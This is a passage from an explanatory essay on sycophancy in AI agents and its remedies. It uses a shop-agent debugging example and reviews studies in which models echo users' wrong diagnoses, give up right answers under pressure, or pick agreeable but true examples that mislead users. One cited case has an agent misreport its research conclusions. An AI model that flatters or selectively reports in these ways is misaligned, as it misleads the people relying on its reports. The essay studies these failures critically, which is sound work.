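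Each configuration diagnosed every case 20 times from the case alone, 20 times with an expert's list of possible diagnoses, and 20 times with a flawed list. The expert's list always included the right diagnosis. To make the flawed list, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the expert's recommended next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They told the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

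With the expert's list, the share of runs in which a model's own list included the right diagnosis rose by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every configuration improved. With the flawed list, that share fell by 5.4 points on average, but the drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

Given these averages, a clinician's list would help overall if it contained the right diagnosis more than about 21% of the time. The threshold should probably be higher for the shop, because the flawed list only left out the right diagnosis, while an owner who is wrong about the cache points the agent to a specific wrong cause.

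Some of the 20-point gain may also come from copying. The right diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model could include it without understanding the case any better. The share of runs that repeated at least three of the expert's diagnoses did rise, from 65.8% to 93.5%. The models also put the right diagnosis first more often, which is harder to explain by copying alone, but Lopez and colleagues couldn't separate copying from better reasoning.

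Echoing matters to the owner because it is hard to notice. If the agent writes "You're right, it's the cache", the owner knows the agent is agreeing with them, but if the cache appears in what looks like the agent's own list of causes, the owner may take it for independent support.

### Correction and resistance

In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues had each model choose the most likely diagnosis from its list. A clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The *correction rate* is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that the model changed to the right one, and the *resistance rate* is the share of initially right diagnoses that it kept. The paper calls these rates corrigibility and resilience.

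| Model | Correction rate | Resistance rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 100.0% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 59% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 53% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 70% |
| GPT-5, with more reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 60% |

If we average how often a model rejects wrong arguments and how often it accepts right ones, a model that always gives in and one that never does both score 50%. By this measure, GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Qwen3 were about equally poor at telling right arguments from wrong ones, though one accepted nearly every argument and the other hardly any. More reasoning made GPT-5 much less likely to accept wrong arguments, but also much less likely to accept right ones.

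Which version of GPT-5 is better depends on how often the user is right when the user and the model disagree. Assuming one of them is right in each disagreement, the version without reasoning ends up with more correct diagnoses if the user is right more than about 40% of the time, and the reasoning version does better below that.

The reasoning version switched to the clinician's diagnosis about four times as often when the clinician was right as when the clinician was wrong, compared with about twice as often for the version without reasoning. A switch by the reasoning version is therefore better evidence that the user's diagnosis is right. Its refusal to switch is very weak evidence that the user is wrong, because it kept its own diagnosis 94% of the time when the clinician was wrong and 74% of the time when the clinician was right.

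The low correction rates may overstate how much these models resist correction. The models had the expert's list, which included the right diagnosis, before the argument began, so a model that chose wrongly had already passed over the right answer. The clinician's arguments also used only facts from the case, so they added no new evidence.

A model could also say that it no longer knows. Fang and colleagues allowed this answer in their tests of wrong medical advice, but models that abandoned a right diagnosis switched to a wrong one more often than they declined to answer.

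### Reasons, bare assertions and implausible ideas

Most models were easier to persuade when the clinician gave reasons. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up the right diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for a plausible wrong one, and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted the wrong one. Being swayed by the reasons is partly sensible, because they were consistent with the facts of the case.

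Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, giving up the right diagnosis in 42.9% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and in 73.9% when the clinician gave none. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which disappeared when the model reasoned at length. Lopez and colleagues suggest that these models may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as an expert's judgement, though they didn't test this. If they are right, an unexplained "I think it's the cache" could sway such an agent more than a message with reasons it could check.

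In 20 of the 21 configurations, an implausible diagnosis was less persuasive than a plausible one. But GPT-4o accepted 78.5% of the diagnoses that only an inexperienced doctor would suggest. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient believed they had an invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome". Within one turn, Gemma 3 27B, a model from 2025, had replaced the right diagnosis at the top of its list with the invented one.

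Small models can also discount good evidence because a user supplies it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models notes that supported the right answers to questions the models had got wrong. The models corrected about 60% of their mistakes when the text was labelled a reference note, but only about 49% when the same text began with "I think". Yet the same models gave up about half of their right answers when a user suggested a wrong one without evidence. An owner who has a receipt with an outdated price may therefore do better to paste it in than to present what it shows as an opinion.

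### Changing what the model reads about the user

The simplest remedy that Lopez and colleagues tried was to add a sentence before the clinician's list saying that the clinician wasn't confident in it. Without this sentence, the flawed list lowered the share of GPT-5's runs that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding the sentence eliminated that drop. Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 70.5% to 67.3% without the sentence and reached 73.0% with it. The expert's list still helped both models and Gemini 3 Flash when the sentence was added.

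This looks like selective deference, but the models couldn't use the admission to decide which lists to trust, because the researchers attached it to good and flawed lists alike. A model can also add a doubtful diagnosis to a list without dropping its own, whereas an agent has to choose one test to run first. The admission did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash return the right diagnosis to first place. The researchers didn't measure correction and resistance rates with these prompts, so the admission might make a model harder to correct in an argument. An owner who is unsure should still say so, since it is true and apparently does little harm.

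The other prompt, added to the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), described the clinician as inexperienced and prone to errors. It had a similar effect on how often the right diagnosis was included, and the expert's list again remained helpful. Neither this prompt nor the admission of uncertainty reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Without them, it repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal next steps in at least one of 20 runs. With either or both, it repeated 37.0% to 51.9%.

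A company could put a similar description of its users into a shop agent's system prompt, but the description would apply to everyone, so the agent would treat even the developer who wrote the payment code as a beginner. An owner's admission of doubt is more specific because it concerns one particular guess.

Telling a model to resist the user works worse. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, to take sides in 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up. They varied which side was the user's but kept the two accounts the same. Both models favoured the user. When told not to be sycophantic, Qwen remained strongly biased towards the user, while GPT-4.1 became biased against the user.

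### More reasoning and repeated runs

More reasoning lowered GPT-5's correction rate but partly protected it against the flawed lists. Its loss from a flawed list fell from 10.4 percentage points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher settings. Qwen3's loss fell from 11.7 to 3.9 points. More reasoning made no consistent difference to Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so a company would have to test its own model before paying for the extra computation.

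Reasoning doesn't always make a model harder to correct. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), whether a model tends to yield or correct itself depends on how much it may write before it answers. When the model has room to reason, even an objection that contains no information can help it find its mistake. One reason the medical experiment had a different result may be that its clinicians argued for a particular diagnosis.

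Another remedy is to run the model many times and keep only what it usually recommends. Lopez and colleagues kept the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the clinicians' potentially fatal suggestions before filtering and 5.3% after. For suggestions that could do moderate harm, the rate fell from 54.6% to 23.0%. The filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful next steps and removed 20.5%.

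The improvement is smaller than it looks for someone who would otherwise run the model once, because the figures before filtering count every suggestion that appeared in at least one of the 20 runs. A suggestion that appeared in only one run would reach about one user in twenty. The filter also can't remove a mistake that the model makes consistently. After filtering, GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions.

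The same would be true in the shop. Suppose each run, after reading the owner's guess, has a 30% chance of wrongly blaming the cache. If the runs are independent, the chance that more than half of 20 runs make this mistake is under 2%. But if each run has a 60% chance of making it, a majority will do so about 76% of the time, so voting makes the agent more likely to be wrong. The agent would also have to limit the repeated runs to ranking causes from the logs, because emptying the live cache 20 times wouldn't give independent results.

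Checking the steps of a model's reasoning may work better than taking the most common of several answers. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, by giving it right and wrong hints on 500 maths problems. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model followed 11.4% of the wrong hints, and taking the most common answer lowered this only to 8.2%. A method that checked the reasoning steps blocked all the wrong hints and accepted 88% of the right ones. When it rejected a right hint, the model solved the problem from scratch, so the main drawback was extra computation. Maths problems suit this method because each step follows from the question, whereas a shop's logs may not record a step needed to check a diagnosis.

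### Training a model to hold its ground

Developers can also train models to resist pressure, but this often makes them worse at accepting evidence. Shapira and colleagues likewise found a link between lower sycophancy and less useful updating. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, training Llama 3.1 to keep right answers under pressure reduced the share it abandoned by 32.9 percentage points. The training also reduced the share of wrong answers the model corrected when shown evidence by about 50 points.

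Training the models on both skills at once helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set, the skills still didn't improve together. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both skills, which may be why they are hard to train separately.

The earlier paper *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar loss in older models. After training on examples of resisting users, models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of right answers that a user offered with the words "I am not sure". Training that instead rewarded good reasoning under uncertainty raised acceptance to between about 65% and 80% on two of the models. A better training method can therefore reduce the trade-off, but these results are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies use as agents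 today.

### Answering before seeing the user's view

In the remaining approach, the model makes its own diagnosis before considering the user's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to build this into a randomised trial with 70 American physicians in the winter of 2024–25. The physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and could then revise them.

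Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using ordinary resources such as medical databases. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9% better when the AI went first. The AI's own answers averaged 87%, so physicians working with the AI didn't outscore the AI alone.

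The system's instructions required the AI to complete an independent analysis "BEFORE making any consideration" of the physician's answers, but the answers still influenced its analysis. In 29 sampled cases where the AI had received the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where it hadn't received the answers. The trial didn't test whether the copying made the AI's diagnoses less accurate, but it made the AI's agreement less useful as a second opinion.

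The instruction probably failed because the model had already read the physician's answers by the time it wrote its own analysis. Christian and Mazor found a similar problem in decisions about loans and promotions. They asked GPT-4.1 to imagine that it hadn't read a person's race and gender and, in the same conversation, gave it a version of the text without those details. On average, this moved its answers further from those it gave when it had never seen the details.

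A separate copy of the model can be blinded to the user's view. For the disputes, Christian and Mazor gave the main model the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. This reduced the bias far more than any instruction did, but some bias returned when the main model made its final decision. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. When the models had to choose whether to consult a copy, they rarely did, and they often gave it too little information. A shop agent would therefore need a program to do the blinding, and the program should show the owner the copy's ranking unchanged.

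If the program uses several copies, it should collect all their rankings before any copy reads another's. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that in 98 of 108 runs, groups of agents that discussed a topic ended with less varied opinions than the same agents working alone.

These disputes were matters of judgement, so they can't show whether blind copies diagnose faults more accurately. Answering first can also make people less open to good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato (2022) found that those who recorded an answer before seeing an AI's advice agreed with the advice less often, whether the advice was right or wrong.

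Models can also abandon a good first diagnosis. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes models that started with strong diagnoses but gave them up because of appeals to authority or misleading logic. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), misleading evidence moved models towards a wrong diagnosis even when they already had enough information to reach the right one. Some movement is reasonable when new evidence arrives, but these shifts often led to the wrong final answer.

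### Writing down what the agent has checked

The most encouraging results on recent models come from *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), a study of five Gemini models up to Gemini 4.0 Argon. Before reading the user's next message, the agent privately writes down its main claims, with its evidence and confidence for each. If the user then makes a vague complaint about a claim the agent is confident in, the agent keeps its work and asks what failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent tests it.

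In one experiment, a simulated user responded to 20 finished reports and calculations, 15 of them good and 5 flawed. The user wrongly criticised the good ones and correctly pointed out the faults in the others. Across the five models, the results were:

| Method | Good work spoiled after a mistaken complaint | Flawed work fixed after a valid one |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
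| Record written after reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

Writing the record before reading the complaint raised the agent's resistance rate from 45% to 88% and left its correction rate almost unchanged. A record that the agent wrote after reading the complaint gave little protection.

Bui also compared the written record with instructions to be stubborn, using an equal number of right and wrong hints on difficult exam questions. Stronger instructions made the models resist more wrong hints but also reject more right ones. On every model tested, the written record balanced resisting wrong hints and accepting right ones at least as well as the instructions did.

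The newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, needed less help with the reports. It spoiled none of its 15 good pieces of work without a record and one with it. But in longer coding sessions, it made unnecessary edits after 57.9% of mistaken complaints without the record and 22.9% with it. Newer models can therefore still act on mistaken complaints, and their results on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

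The method depends on the quality of what the agent writes down. Smaller models that recorded a wrong first calculation sometimes kept it even after the user gave a helpful hint. An agent could also write a mistaken complaint into a later record as if it had verified the complaint. Bui tested only Gemini models. The mistaken complaints were usually brief objections without a failing case, which are easier to resist than a detailed but wrong explanation.

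The shop owner's guess comes in the first message, before the agent has checked anything, so a record made then would contain only the agent's own guesses. The method becomes useful after the first tests. Suppose the agent reports that the pool is at fault and the owner replies, "No, it's the cache." If the agent's record shows that the cached prices behind 60 failed orders matched the database, the agent can keep its diagnosis and ask what the owner has seen. If the record shows no such comparison, the agent should make one now.

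## How the test is chosen and reported, and what the user learns from it

The shop owner will act on the agent's report, perhaps by paying the developer to replace the cache. Finally, the three positions disagree about whether following the owner's lead leaves the owner better informed. People who would test the cache first expect that if the owner is wrong, a clean result will show the owner the mistake. Their critics fear that an agent looking for cache faults will find something odd, mention it, and make the owner more certain of a wrong idea. The outcome depends on which check the agent runs and how it describes the result.

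### Checks that could go against the cache

Suppose the agent looks through 50 entries in the cache and finds an outdated price. This is weak evidence for the owner's guess that the cache is faulty, because a healthy cache also contains some outdated entries. If one entry in twenty is normally out of date, a search of 50 will turn up at least one about 92% of the time. Even if a faulty cache were certain to contain one, the finding would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.08, so it should raise a 15% estimate to 16%.

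The agent learns much more by switching the cache off on a copy of the shop and running 200 recorded orders through it. If an order still fails with the same error, the cache can't be the only cause. With one order in fifty failing, the test would show at least one such failure about 98% of the time if the fault were elsewhere. A run with no failures would therefore strongly support the owner's hypothesis, raising the probability that the cache is the cause from 15% to about 91%.

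The agent also has to run the same orders with the cache on, and about four of them should fail. If none do, the copy doesn't reproduce the problem, perhaps because it has too few customers to use up the connection pool. The clean run with the cache off is then not evidence that the cache causes the failures. Switching off the cache in the live shop would make the database busier, as emptying it does, so the test itself could cause failures. Google warns its engineers about misleading results like these. In its example, an engineer can't reach a database from a workstation and suspects the network, but a firewall is blocking only the workstation.

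People often choose tests that can't prove their ideas wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) describes a 1960 study in which Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether these fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and proposed 8, 10, 12 would hear "yes" and learn nothing about the mistake. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. They had proposed about 1.8 triples that broke their own guess for every one that fitted it, compared with about 0.24 among the others.

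But a test that starts from the owner's idea can be a good one. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a "positive test strategy", or looking where the hypothesis predicts an effect. Checking failed orders for outdated prices is a positive test, and it can still refute the hypothesis. If 57 of 60 failed orders used current prices, outdated prices can't be the main cause.

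Language models make Wason's mistake too. Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to several models, the strongest being Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most mainly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Prompts that psychologists had developed for people raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in the six models that reasoned before answering, but helped the others less consistently. One prompt was to pick a property of the last test and try the opposite. For example, after checking failed orders for products with new prices, the agent in the shop could check orders for products whose prices hadn't changed for months. If those fail just as often, outdated prices aren't the explanation.

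### Agents that search only where the user points

In a recent experiment, a user's guess kept some agents from finding the evidence against it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents answer questions about invented people and events by searching a small set of documents. The set contained evidence for a right answer and a wrong one. In one condition, the user suggested the wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost compared with when the user offered no guess on the same questions.

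| Model | Right answers | Runs that found counter-evidence | Runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The two GPT models often failed to find the counter-evidence, Qwen3-Next often found it but didn't open it, and GLM-5 usually read it and still lost accuracy. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy, so not all current models have this problem.

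The search tool may explain part of the GPT models' loss. It matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name mostly returned documents about that name. Likewise, if the agent in the shop searches the logs for "cache", it will find hundreds of lines about the cache and none about the pool, whatever the cause.

Telling the model to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23 points in Qwen3-Next and 30 in GLM-5. But it lowered accuracy by 10.5 points in MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened more of the counter-evidence. A company would therefore have to test the instruction on its own agent.

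### How true examples can mislead a careful owner

Suppose the agent again finds outdated prices in three of 60 failed orders, and sends the owner only those three. The message is true, and may even comply with the developers' rules against flattery, but it will mislead an owner who assumes the agent picked the orders at random. If the cache is at fault, every failed order should have an outdated price, and if it isn't, only about one in twenty should. Three randomly chosen orders with outdated prices would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, enough to raise a 15% estimate to 99.9%. The 57 orders the agent left out show that the cache explains almost none of the failures.

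Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen to somebody who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. In their model, the user has seen some data, d₀, and tells an AI one hypothesis, chosen with a probability equal to the user's belief in it. An impartial AI replies with new data from the real world. Over many rounds, the user's belief then settles on the truth, provided the truth is among the hypotheses the user considers. A sycophantic AI instead replies with the kind of data that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. The user takes the reply, d₁, for independent evidence and updates on it. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might name and the replies the AI might give, the user's belief in any hypothesis h doesn't change:

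average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

For example, suppose many owners each think the cache is 40% likely to be at fault, so 40% of them name it. An example shows an outdated price 80% of the time if the cache is at fault and 20% of the time if it isn't, but the AI picks examples as if whatever the owner named were the cause. Then 44% of owners see an outdated price and raise their estimate to 73%, while 56% see a current price and lower theirs to 14%. The average estimate is still 40%, whether or not the cache is at fault. But an owner who keeps naming the cache sees an outdated price 80% of the time and eventually becomes almost certain it is at fault.

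The "perfect" reasoner's one mistake is to assume that the AI's examples are impartial. In simulations, warning users about this only partly corrected it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations in which the warned user tried to estimate how sycophantic the chatbot was and discounted its replies accordingly. Warned users became 99% sure of something false less often than unwarned ones. But a chatbot that stated only true facts, and picked the agreeable ones in at least a fifth of its replies, still misled them more often than an impartial chatbot did. Selected truths misled warned users more often than invented facts did, probably because the selection is harder to detect.

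Batista and Griffiths also tested their prediction on 557 people, using a version of Wason's puzzle in which the rule was "all three numbers must be even". Everybody started with 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more triples, one at a time, and they guessed again after each. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose the triples:

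| Chatbot's triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about the choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% of people found the rule. People who used the ordinary chatbot, which had no such instructions, were wrong about as often as those who saw only agreeing examples, and they also became more confident.

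The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that contradicting people helps them more than agreeing with them. The clearest gain came from random triples, which were chosen without regard to the person's guess. Most people who saw them still didn't find the rule, but they became much less sure of a wrong one. More of them also left before the final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% of those who saw agreeing triples), which may have affected the comparison. The puzzle took about five minutes and nothing depended on it, so the results are weak evidence of how far a shop owner would be misled. But they suggest that the agent should show the owner a random sample of failed orders and say how many it looked at.

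### Novices who didn't notice

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied a task closer to the shop's. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to improve two badly performing prediction models, each with four planted faults. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one task and a less sycophantic one for the other, and the researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which task. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received another model's notes on the student's misconceptions. Only the highly sycophantic one had instructions to support the student's beliefs.

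Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Before and after using the chatbot, the students also rated 12 statements about each task from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot moved their confidence towards the truth, especially where they had started out wrong, while the sycophantic one made no reliable difference. The number of statements they got right didn't differ reliably between the chatbots, so the main effect was on how firmly they held their beliefs.

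Students asked both chatbots a similar share of misguided questions and relied on both about equally. But Bo and colleagues classified 47% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot as unhelpful over-reliance, compared with 3% for the other. One student asked a misguided question, received irrelevant code that matched it, and spent several rounds trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

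Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice the sycophancy, and on average the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Some noticed a difference but blamed their own questions. An owner may also be unable to tell an agent that has tested the cache from one that has simply accepted the guess, unless the agent describes the test.

A correction doesn't always work either. Another student was sure that a model wasn't overfitting, which means learning the training examples so closely that it handles new ones poorly. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly disagreed, but the student ignored its advice and later gave it a low rating for reliability.

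Bo and colleagues deliberately made one chatbot very sycophantic, so their results don't show how much harm an ordinary assistant does. The students also only half understood the problems they worked on, but the same is true of the owner, who knows the shop but not its code.

### Corrections that get lost in the answer

An agent may say that the cache is healthy and still leave the owner working on it. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, found this pattern in medical advice. They collected 1,103 health questions from Reddit in which the patient had assumed something false or unsafe and a clinician had corrected the assumption instead of answering the question as asked. They gave 100 of these questions to five models.

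GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88 of the 100 answers, but 73 also gave information that treated a false assumption as sound. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78 and 60. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to remove a splinter from a red toe. She needs to see a doctor urgently, because people with diabetes can quickly develop serious foot infections. GPT-5 warns her about infection and then explains how to remove the splinter.

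Physicians who reviewed the answers found that the rest of the text often "drowned out" the correction. The correction took up 5% of the text or less in 3 of 10 GPT-5 answers that contained one. Even when the researchers listed the false assumptions for the models, GPT-5 went along with them in 60 answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33, so recognising the assumptions wasn't the only difficulty. The models are about a year old. Every question in the collection needed correcting, so the study can't show how often models correct patients who are right.

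In the shop, the equivalent would be one sentence saying that the cached prices are fine, followed by a page on how to improve the cache. The owner would reasonably conclude that the cache needs work. If the agent has found a way to speed up the cache, it can mention that separately, once the owner understands that a faster cache won't stop the failures.

### What the agent should tell the owner

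The agent should say what it tested, how it chose the orders and how many it examined, because finding outdated prices in three of three orders is very different from finding them in three of 60. It should also say what result would have counted against the owner's hypothesis. Otherwise, the owner can't tell whether the test could have shown that the cache wasn't at fault or whether the agent was just looking for anything wrong with it.

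Thinking of a finding that would weaken the leading explanation may also improve the diagnosis. Marozzo and Liò built an agent that names such a finding and asks the user about it. When they removed this step, the agent's average score on 100 mechanical, electrical and plumbing problems fell from 79.2 to 74.0 out of 100.

If the agent disagrees with the owner, it should say so at the beginning and give the evidence. It should also list what it hasn't checked, including anything that could still prove the owner right. If it names an alternative and then dismisses it, it should have a good reason. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that created artificial data and concluded from it that no model could exceed 85% accuracy. In its report, the agent considered whether the data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and rejected it for irrelevant reasons.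 An earlier version of its experiment, with easier data, had reached 100%.

For the shop, a report might look like this (the figures are invented):

> The cache probably isn't causing the failures. If outdated prices were to blame, nearly every failed order should contain one, but I picked 60 failed orders at random and found only 3 that did, the same number as in 60 successful orders. I think the shop is running out of database connections. Every connection was busy at 54 of the 60 failures, but at only 5 of the 60 successful orders. I don't know why they run out. Tuesday's library update may be failing to release them, and testing that will take about 20 minutes. I couldn't check stock levels because the log doesn't record them, so the cache could still play a part. Did you see something that made you suspect it? I haven't changed anything in the shop.

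The owner can repeat the check on a few failed orders, which may persuade them if they doubt the agent's report. The question near the end gives the owner a chance to mention a customer's receipt or last spring's failure. If the agent had found outdated prices in 58 of the 60 failed orders, it should say just as plainly that the owner was right.

### Do such reports slow experts down?

A developer who knows the shop well may want only the words "connection pool" and a link to the log. Some evidence suggests that extra material slows people down. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of words contained a given theme. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per judgement, while those who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds and were just as accurate. In an earlier study, *From Evidence to Decision*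 (2024), people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis took about as long as people who received a recommendation, and were less likely to follow wrong advice. Whether extra material slows people down therefore seems to depend on the task and how the material is displayed.

Benk and Miller also found that recommendations made people accept a theme on weaker evidence, and that people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. The participants weren't professionals, so this is only weak evidence about developers. The study also raises a problem for the report above, because the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. The shift wasn't necessarily harmful, since people had been very reluctant to accept themes and overall accuracy didn't change. But adding reasons to a verdict may make readers more willing to accept it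 without improving their judgment of it.

Technical users may accept some delay in return for a clearer process. Ten of them tried Marozzo and Liò's agent and a chatbot that answered immediately. They rated the agent lower for speed (3.0 out of 5, against 4.8) but higher for trust (4.5 against 2.9) and overall (4.5 against 3.0). However, the sample was small, and most of the delay came from answering the agent's questions.

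The sample report is about 125 words and takes roughly half a minute to read, whereas a developer who doesn't know that the agent has already checked the prices might spend 15 minutes checking them again. Google tells its engineers to write down which tests they ran and what they saw, partly to avoid this kind of repetition. For an expert, the agent can put the details in a file and shorten the report to two lines: "The cause is probably the connection pool, not the cache. All connections were busy at 54 of 60 failures, and prices were outdated in only 3. I haven't checked the library or stock levels yet."
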